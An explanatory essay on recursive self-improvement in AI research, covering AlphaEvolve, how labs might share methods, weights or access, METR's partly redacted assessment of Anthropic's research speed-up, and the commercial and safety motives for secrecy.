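# Would frontier AI labs share recursive self-improvement techniques, and would secrecy keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals?

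## What are recursive self-improvement techniques, and what would it mean to share them?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. The organisations closest to it are the frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current capability. These labs already use their models to help build the next ones. A lab that found a much faster way to do so would have to choose whether to publish the method, sell access to it or keep it secret. The choice would matter to rival companies and governments, which might want to copy the method, and to anyone worried about terrorists or criminals getting hold of very capable AI.

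I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and presumably those could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

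Good's two steps show that a better machine would follow the first one, but not that the gains would stay large from one round to the next. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (as worded in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A simple sum shows why this premise matters. If each unit of improvement in an AI system lets the system find r further units, the total is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, which comes to 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is 1 or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that today's loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this much cruder sum, his estimate puts r at about 0.1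 to 0.2, so each unit of progress from people would yield between 1.1 and 1.25 units in all. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be the next to do so.

People also use the term for different things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs become more productive and the gains compound; both are in Cunningham's collection. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and now works at OpenAI, draws nearly the same distinction in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. His "weak recursion" is any technology that helps make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools did for Iron Age smiths. His "strong recursion" is a technology that plans and develops its successor alone, which as far as he knows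 has never happened. The companies also use the term differently, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Elon Musk, for instance, said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next one, but that the process was not yet fully automated.

It is clearest to distinguish RSI from AI R&D automation, which *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. Such automation already exists, and it comes in degrees. RSI in the strict sense is the end point, where no human takes part. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in its *Technical primer*, as does Anthropic in *When AI builds itself*, which adds "We are not there yet".

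In late 2026 several frontier labs report that AI writes most of their new code, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. People still set the research priorities. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Undisclosed ones could exist, because labs do not report systematically on how much of their research AI does.

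### A technique in detail: AlphaEvolve

A self-improvement technique is any method that lets AI do more or better AI research. Most commercially important ones are private, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one at length, a system that searches for better computer programs by a process loosely modelled on natural selection.

A person starts the system by supplying a description of the problem, a program that already solves it (even badly), and an evaluator, which is software that runs and scores any proposed solution. The system then repeats a loop. It takes some of the better programs found so far from a database and puts them into a prompt, and large language models write altered versions of the code. Google uses two models, the quick and cheap Gemini Flash to try many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for fewer, better ones. The evaluator then runs and scores each new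 program. Correct programs with high scores go into the database for use in the next round's prompts.

Picking only the top scorers would soon fill the database with near-copies of one decent solution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes remedies. One is to let several populations of programs evolve separately. Another, an algorithm called MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, so a short program does not have to beat a long one to stay in the database.

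AlphaEvolve is a self-improvement technique because it runs on Gemini models and Google used it to speed up Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs repeatedly during training. The kernel ran 23 percent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. Google DeepMind also reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, and that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of TPUs, the chips on which Google trains its models.

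These are the company's own figures. A 23 percent speed-up of the kernel cut training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the kernel took up about a twentieth of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that twentieth, and speeding up any one part of AI research can likewise save no more than the time that part takes. A lab gets large gains by running such a search on hundreds of parts at once, or by finding a technique that works on the parts that take longest.

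The other limit is the evaluator, because it is easy to measure how fast a kernel runs but hard to measure the worth of a research question. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent progress has come mostly in tasks with automatically checkable answers, which doesn't show that models are getting better at the rest of research. He cites an experiment in which AI agents were given the research questions of unpublished papers. They managed the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses and at recognizing when an approach had failed and they should start again. This is decent evidence against strict RSI in the near term, but much weaker evidence against a large speed-up, since much of AI research is engineering with checkable results. AISI also reports that in some projects AI systems already propose and test their own ideas, with people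 judging which to pursue.

### Other kinds of technique

In their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner and colleagues divide AI research into two jobs. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Engineers write and fix code, keep experiments running and assemble data. Most known recursive self-improvement techniques help with the engineering work.

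Agent software is the program that runs a model and lets it act over hours or days. It gives the model tools and notes to work from, splits a job among many copies of the model and checks their work. The same model can do noticeably more with good agent software than with bad.

To train a model with reinforcement learning, a lab needs tasks and graders. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. People used to write the tasks themselves, which was slow. One employee of a frontier lab told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Labs also use language models at massive scale for grading that once required a person's judgement.

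Data recipes specify which text to train a model on, which to throw out, and how to have an existing model write practice material for its successor. Experiment infrastructure is the set of systems that launch, monitor and compare test runs. ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives some idea of the scale a university can manage. According to *Self-Improvement*, in the newsletter AI Central, it ran 1,773 experiments on its own in 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip on which most AI runs) and found 105 new designs for one component of a language model. If a GPU rents for two or three dollars an hour, the whole search cost between $40,000 and $60,000. Many people could afford that, but far fewer could afford to train a frontier model around one of those designs.

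All of these methods produce algorithmic insights, which are ideas that get more capability from the same computing power and that a person can carry in their head. AlphaEvolve, for example, is a technique, and the faster way it found to divide a matrix multiplication is an insight. A lab may well publish a technique and hide the insights it yields, or do the reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the combined effect of such insights a "compute multiplier". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports his estimate that a single lab gains roughly a factor of four a year with people doing the research.

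### The degrees of sharing

A lab could share three separate things: its research method, the finished model, and access to the model. The finished model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Access means being able to send requests to a model that stays on the lab's computers. There are at least seven steps between sharing nothing and full release, and a lab can take some of them without the others.

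| What the lab shares | What the recipient gains | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| That a speed-up exists | A reason to look for one | The idea, and everything needed to use it: computing power, data, skilled staff, a strong starting model |
| How large it is | A basis for deciding how much to spend on looking | The same |
| The idea | A direction, and fewer false starts | The settings and details that make it work, and the means to use it |
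| The full recipe | Enough to rebuild the method | Working code, practice in using it, computing power, data, a strong starting model |
| The code | Working software | A strong model to run inside it, computing power, problems with good tests, people who can steer it |
| The weights | The finished model, free of the lab's supervision | Hardware to run it; the data and methods behind it, and so the means to build its successor |
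| Paid access | The use of the model's abilities | The weights, the method, and any use that the lab refuses |

Google has taken AlphaEvolve through several of these steps. In May 2025 it announced the system, reported the size of some gains, explained the idea and published a white paper describing much of the method, but it kept the code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve on research problems in mathematics, lists three similar open-source systems that outsiders wrote after the release: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces a fourth, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. The comparison is loose, because the CodeEvolve team compared its own runs with Google's published numbers and could not match the budgets. Still, for a method this simple, the published description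 proved nearly as useful to outsiders as the code would have been.

None of those groups gained what Google did, though, because a one percent cut in the cost of training Gemini is worth a lot of money only to a company that trains Gemini. The benefit of a technique scales with the resources its holder already has, mainly computing power. Ball points out that a lab's automated engineering, experiment design and data generation all run on inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models rather than train them, and that every frontier lab has expanded it enormously. The same agent software does less for somebody who can afford ten copies of a model than for a lab that runs many thousands. Toner and colleagues list other things a research organisation needs that no technique supplies, such as raising money, hiring, and buying and managing hardware.

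Skill is also hard to share because it includes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions don't convey. Even AlphaEvolve, which looks simple on paper, takes some tacit knowledge to use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, found that subject experts who had full use of the system throughout still put significant effort over many months into learning which constraints and scoring rules would steer it towards valid solutions.

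Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need the technique used to make it, because the file already contains whatever the lab's secret methods put into the model. A few labs let anyone download their models' weights, and these are called open-weight models. Once the file is out, the lab cannot see what people do with it or take it back.

Paid access comes last in the table because it makes a model's abilities available to the most people, though it reveals less about the method than a good technical paper would. Google sells AlphaEvolve this way. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026. The customer supplies the problem, a scoring test and a starting program, and Google's models improve the program. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used it to double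 the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna bought the benefit of a self-improvement technique without needing its code. The lab can monitor usage and turn customers away. It can also practise staged access, giving a capable model to selected users, such as people who defend computer networks, before the public gets it or instead of the public.

A customer with access to a model can collect its answers and train another model on them to reproduce some of its abilities, which is called distillation. Distillation is one route of diffusion, the spread of a method, model or ability from its first holder to others. The lag is the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in models that others can obtain. Methods, weights and access each diffuse by different routes and with different lags, so the abilities a lab's methods produced can appear elsewhere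 even if the lab keeps those methods secret.

### Terrorists, criminals and state-backed teams

A non-state actor is a group or person not acting for a government. The term includes charities and multinational companies, but in discussions of AI misuse it nearly always means terrorist and criminal groups. These groups differ so much in money, staff and patience that what is true of one is often not true of another.

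A small criminal crew is a handful of people who want money soon. They may be good programmers, but they buy or rent most of their tools. They can pay for a subscription or download an open-weight model, and they have neither the hardware nor a reason to train a large model themselves. A well-funded terrorist group may have millions of dollars, premises, a few members with scientific training and years to prepare, and some such groups want to kill as many people as they can. Such a group could buy a fair number of GPUs, but it could not easily assemble the data centres and hundreds of specialists needed to build a frontier model, especially while hiding from the police.

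Strictly speaking, a state-backed team is not a non-state actor, but governments work through contractors and through criminals they tolerate, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker had state backing. Such a team can draw on public money, legal protection at home, material stolen by intelligence services, and perhaps a national AI company with its own data centres.

For a crew or a terrorist group, the last two steps, weights and access, matter most. A recipe for training better models is of little use to people who don't train models. Agent software is the main exception, because it gets more out of any model a group can already run or rent. Of the outsiders, only the state-backed team would find a lab's research methods valuable in themselves, as it may have the computing power and staff to use them.

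## Why would a lab keep these techniques to itself?

In the clearest case so far of a lab guarding its methods, Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative in eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, gives an estimate of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models, but much less of the evidence behind it.

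### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Few outsiders have seen as much of a frontier lab as METR saw of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees to the work. They worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about fifteen interviews. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, the computing power spent in each area, and notes on which employees were behind which advances. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance.

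METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the redacted evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, and wrote that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them.

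The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is spread, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included all developers' models, it got 1.4. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, with a different method. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports his argument that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that this jump makes the whole line look steeper. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. He may well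 be right, but outsiders can't check the redacted parts.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, a figure also reported in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four fifths of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may speed up by less than that, because a researcher who can set up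 an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* also reprints METR's caveats in German. METR could be overstating the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and understating it if some growth rates have risen again recently. It saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

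Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the cuts in a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

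A rival who read the full report, which is about a hundred pages long, could learn which parts of training had sped up most and which expected obstacles had turned out not to matter, and could then skip the experiments from which Anthropic learned this. The notes on who had contributed what would be useful to a recruiter.

McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR went further, saying that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", The Indian Express reports. The public has decent grounds for trusting that judgement. METR takes no payment from the labs, although they give it access and free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) publicly wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But honest people can still read ambiguous evidence differently, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating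 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. I am therefore fairly confident that Anthropic has sped up, but much less confident about how much.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. According to Rodriguez, the company gave part of the answer in a filing for its stock-market listing, where it said it had crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one year and was evaluating the implications.

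### A lead that grows

Any company has some reason to hide a useful technique. It has a stronger reason if the technique speeds up research, because the company's lead over competitors grows for as long as the secret lasts.

Suppose two labs are level, and each makes one year of progress per year. Lab A finds a technique that doubles its pace and keeps it secret for a year. By the end of that year, A leads Lab B by one year of progress at the old pace. B then gets the technique and doubles its pace too, so it needs six months to make up that year of progress. A keeps advancing at the same pace, so B stays six months behind. If A had published the technique after three months, it would have led by three months of progress at the old pace, which takes about six weeks at the new pace.

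By contrast, a one-off gain, such as a better data recipe, might improve the next model as much as three more months of ordinary research would, but it doesn't change the pace of research.

| What lab A discovers | A's lead after 3 months of secrecy | A's lead after 12 months of secrecy | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technique that doubles research pace | 3 months of old-pace progress | 12 months of old-pace progress | The lead stops growing but remains |
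| A one-off gain worth 3 months | 3 months of old-pace progress | 3 months of old-pace progress | B adopts the gain and the lead disappears |

Lab A's lead grows with each month it keeps the technique secret, and A keeps what it has added even if the secret then gets out. Keeping the one-off gain secret for another month only maintains the same lead for that month.

More generally, if a technique multiplies the pace by s and stays secret for a time T, the lead is (s − 1) × T of old-pace progress, which takes (s − 1) × T ÷ s to cover at the new pace. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for s, a secret kept for one year would give a lead of about three to eight months at the new pace. That lead is always shorter than T, so however powerful the technique is, the rival ends up behind by less time than the secret lasted. This is still true if the technique improves itself. Suppose A's pace doubles for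 six months and then quadruples. After a year, A leads by two years of old-pace progress, three quarters of it gained in the second half. But a rival who then gets the current version also moves at four times the old pace, and so is again six months behind.

The illustration assumes that B finds nothing similar on its own, but real rivals are all looking. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei also calls a six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, the calculation above would put it about six months further ahead of its rivals a year later. A gap of only a few months suggests that other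 labs already have much of the same speed-up, unless Anthropic started from behind. When labs are this close, even the six weeks gained by keeping a technique secret for three months before publishing it would be worth having.

### Patents and investors

Companies in many industries can publish an invention and still profit from it, because a patent lets them stop others from using it. Patents protect AI training methods poorly. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to patents that merely use standard machine learning on a new kind of data. A new training method can still qualify, and Google holds a patent on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But such a patent is hard to enforce, because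 the method runs inside a rival's data centre and may leave no visible trace in the product. The patent must also explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it.

Recursive self-improvement would weaken patents further. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the same appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law, so a lab might be unable to patent a technique that its AI system conceived alone.

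Trade-secret law protects a lab's techniques only while they stay secret, and only if the lab takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. The lab can sue anyone who steals a technique, but not a rival that works it out independently. A lab that lets its researchers discuss a method freely at conferences can lose its legal claim as well as its lead, so its lawyers have reason to advise silence even about ideas of doubtful value.

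Investors also give a lab reason to keep its methods secret. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, along with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If he reads it correctly, these techniques are a large part of what shareholders are paying for, and few of them would want the company to give those away. But investors also want revenue, which comes from selling access to models, so they have reason to want the models sold widely while the techniques stay secret.

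### Rivals, misuse and governments

McCandlish's second reason is safety. He argues that the faster AI progress accelerates, the faster its risks grow, so a lab that publishes its methods raises the danger by speeding everyone up. The argument has some merit, because if every lab moves from one generation to the next in half the time, each has half as long to test a model before using it to build another. A lab with a lead can also pause more easily than one that is behind. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

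But secrecy slows only the other labs. Critics quoted by The Indian Express call Anthropic's position contradictory because it warns about acceleration while apparently accelerating. I think McCandlish's argument still holds, but only if Anthropic uses a good part of its lead to be cautious. If it uses the whole lead to get further ahead, the dangerous models will arrive just as early, from one company instead of several.

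Fear of misuse is a much stronger reason to restrict access to finished models than to hide research methods. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, notes that Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until it improves the software that detects and blocks harmful requests. But neither of McCandlish's reasons mentions terrorists or criminals, and the stated aim of the redactions was to avoid helping "other AI developers". This is unsurprising because terrorists and criminals don't train frontier models. A published technique could still help them indirectly if a careless developer used it to build a very capable model and released the weights, since anyone could then use the model.

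Governments could also demand secrecy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the rule did not cover ideas. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government order an applicant to keep a patent application secret, but the government can't use it against a lab that never applies for a patent.

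As of late 2026, little of the pressure on labs to keep these techniques secret visibly comes from the government. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Anthropic is tightening its security without being ordered to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Officials in Washington have an obvious reason to welcome this, given the gap Amodei describes between American and Chinese models.

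### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

Both motives lead a lab to hide its methods, so no one can tell from the redactions which matters more. The motives lead to different decisions when safety requires the lab to give something up.

A lab that hides a technique can keep using it, so it gives up much less than a lab that withholds a finished product. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus for its listing that safeguards against model theft had delayed its next model, and it warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*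 (2026) reports. Anthropic's acceptance of these setbacks is evidence of a safety motive.

They are weaker evidence than they look, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates. Techtrenches.dev makes this objection and adds that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

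A lab worried about acceleration in general would also limit its own use of the technique. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction: for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Two weeks is short, Anthropic decides which work is exempt, and it has not said that anyone outside the company checks. A longer wait that an independent evaluator could confirm would be much stronger evidence that a lab is worried about acceleration, because the lab would have no commercial reason to wait.

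It also matters whether a lab hides information that would not help a rival. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. A factor of two was Anthropic's own threshold, and the company planned to have much stronger security in place by the time it got there.

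"Less than two" was literally true, since the number was 1.97. But knowing the exact number would not help a rival achieve it, so fear of revealing the method cannot explain the vaguer wording. I take this as the best available evidence that something besides safety shapes what Anthropic withholds, whether commercial interest or an ordinary reluctance to announce that it has reached its own limit.

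Anthropic's later behavior could also help show why it redacted the evidence. If the aim was to protect its lead, that reason disappears once rivals have the method, so it would be informative to see whether Anthropic releases the evidence then. A lab that mainly fears speeding up its competitors should also have fewer objections to showing the evidence in confidence to people who don't train models. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. Anthropic's response to such a demand would reveal a lot about its priorities.

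Even a lab with no interest in safety would have a strong enough commercial motive to keep secret a technique that doubled its pace of progress. Whether a lab's concern for safety is sincere therefore matters less than it seems for predicting what it will do.

### How the labs came to publish less

OpenAI's founders discussed sharing less of their research within weeks of announcing the organisation. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its research director, wrote to Elon Musk and others that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He worried that if AI's abilities made a sudden, self-accelerating jump and OpenAI had published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could build an unsafe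 AI first. But he thought sharing was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk. Both kinds of motive were therefore present ten years before METR's report.

OpenAI said something similar publicly in its 2018 charter, which stated that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. The first prominent test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model built by a research team that Amodei led. OpenAI described the method in a paper but released only a small version of the model, citing the risk of malicious use. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI withheld the weights temporarily, which is nearly the reverse of what Anthropic now does with its methods.

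When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the method secret too. Its technical report ran to almost a hundred pages but omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever, who had helped make the decision, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4 to anyone who wanted to pay.

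Google had been more open for longer. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The lab still publishes a great deal, and it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. But by then Google's data centres had been using a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve for more than a year. In the two-lab example above, withholding a technique that doubles the pace would leave rivals three months behind after a six-month embargo, about the size of the gaps Amodei describes. A fixed embargo also fits a commercial motive better than a fear of misuse, because a dangerous idea would still be dangerous after six months.

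In 2026, Anthropic went further than OpenAI, which had withheld the details of one model. Anthropic redacted evidence about how fast it was improving all of its models, and why, from a report it had invited.

### What AI researchers expected

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether labs would release models that can do AI research. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. Some joined because earlier participants had recommended them.

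Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of the 25, for those who expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. The numbers are small, and the authors used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the answers into categories, so the difference between 10 of 20 and 17 of 25 doesn't deserve much weight. People who agree to talk about this subject may also take the idea more seriously than those who declined.

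Competitive advantage came up as a reason in 12 interviews, and fear that abilities would spread to others in only 6. Ten participants said that labs are short of computing power, which arguments about secrecy often leave out. A chip serving a customer can't run the lab's own experiments at the same time. One former frontier-lab researcher reckoned that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab loses money by selling that computing for much less than $1 million. A lab could therefore stop offering its best model to free up computing power for research, even if it didn't want to hide anything.

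However, ten participants pointed to financial pressure against secrecy. A startup founder thought people overrate the chances of secrecy, because labs have to keep raising billions of dollars and need growing revenue to show investors. Seven expected governments to step in, and one of them, who worked at a frontier lab, thought the FBI would raid a company that tried to hoard such a system.

A year later, both camps can claim to be partly right. Anthropic sells access to models that do much of its own engineering. But it also finished training three newer models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when METR published its report. METR knew them only by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. One academic in the study had predicted a version of this, in which a lab would keep a large model to itself and distil it into cheaper ones for customers, partly so that rivals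 could not distil the large one themselves.

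## Why might a lab share them?

Most organisations that do AI research have no lead to protect, and several of them publish self-improvement techniques. Some do it to hire better people, some to weaken a stronger competitor or sell another product, and some because they think no company should hold such methods alone.

### Researchers who want to publish

Publishing builds a scientist's reputation, which helps them get their next job. An employer that allows publication may therefore be able to hire the same person for less money. To measure this effect, Stern surveyed biologists who were choosing between job offers (*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, 1999).

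Stern, an economist at MIT, found that employers that let their scientists publish offered about 25 percent less pay. He compared the job offers each person received, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would hide the effect in a comparison across scientists. His main sample had 66 biologists with 166 offers between them. More than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on the dozen or so that didn't.

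Scientists also differ a lot in how much they care about publishing. *The Price of Silence*, which uses a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports that some would give it up without extra pay. Those who wanted to publish mainly to get a better job asked for less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more, which is a problem for a secretive lab because these are the people it most wants to hire.

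A rich AI company can afford to pay researchers enough to make up for not publishing. Salaries in Stern's sample averaged a little over $60,000, so a 25% difference in pay was about $15,000. In 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*. Employees who own shares in a lab also have a personal reason to keep its secrets. Researchers' wish to publish therefore matters most to universities and small companies, which can't match the pay. Recursive self-improvement would weaken this reason to allow publication even at a small company, because the more research AI does, the fewer researchers a lab has to attract.

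Firms also publish to learn from others. Stern describes open science as a "ticket of admission" because a firm that takes part hears about other people's discoveries earlier and in more detail. A lab well ahead of everyone else has less to learn this way than one trying to catch up.

### Giving away what a competitor sells

A company can profit from giving away an idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Even if every other company copies the method, the inventor can dig up its own ore. Software companies do something similar when they give a program away and charge for technical support.

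AI models make chips more valuable, so a chip company wants good models to be cheap and plentiful. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, gives away its Nemotron models and publishes much of the data and many of the methods behind them. Alibaba, which rents out computing power, releases many of its Qwen models for a similar reason. A published self-improvement technique could benefit such companies even more than a published model, because using it requires running a great many experiments on chips.

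Chip companies have less reason to welcome a technique that gets more out of each chip. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model it had trained cheaply, investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. But Nvidia's sales kept growing, probably in part because people use more AI when it gets cheaper.

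A company whose models trail the leader's loses little by giving them away, because customers won't pay much for the second-best model. Each customer who switches to the free model also stops paying the leader, which then has less money to spend on its next model. Trailing companies therefore have a reason to publish their weights, and also methods that help other trailing companies catch up.

Outsiders may also improve what a company releases. Meta's researchers created PyTorch, now the standard software for building AI models, and Meta benefits whenever anyone improves it. When Meta released a large model in October, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for running it quickly and training it further, including by reinforcement learning. If enough developers get used to such tools, later improvements will tend to fit Meta's models, and new employees will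 already know how to use the tools.

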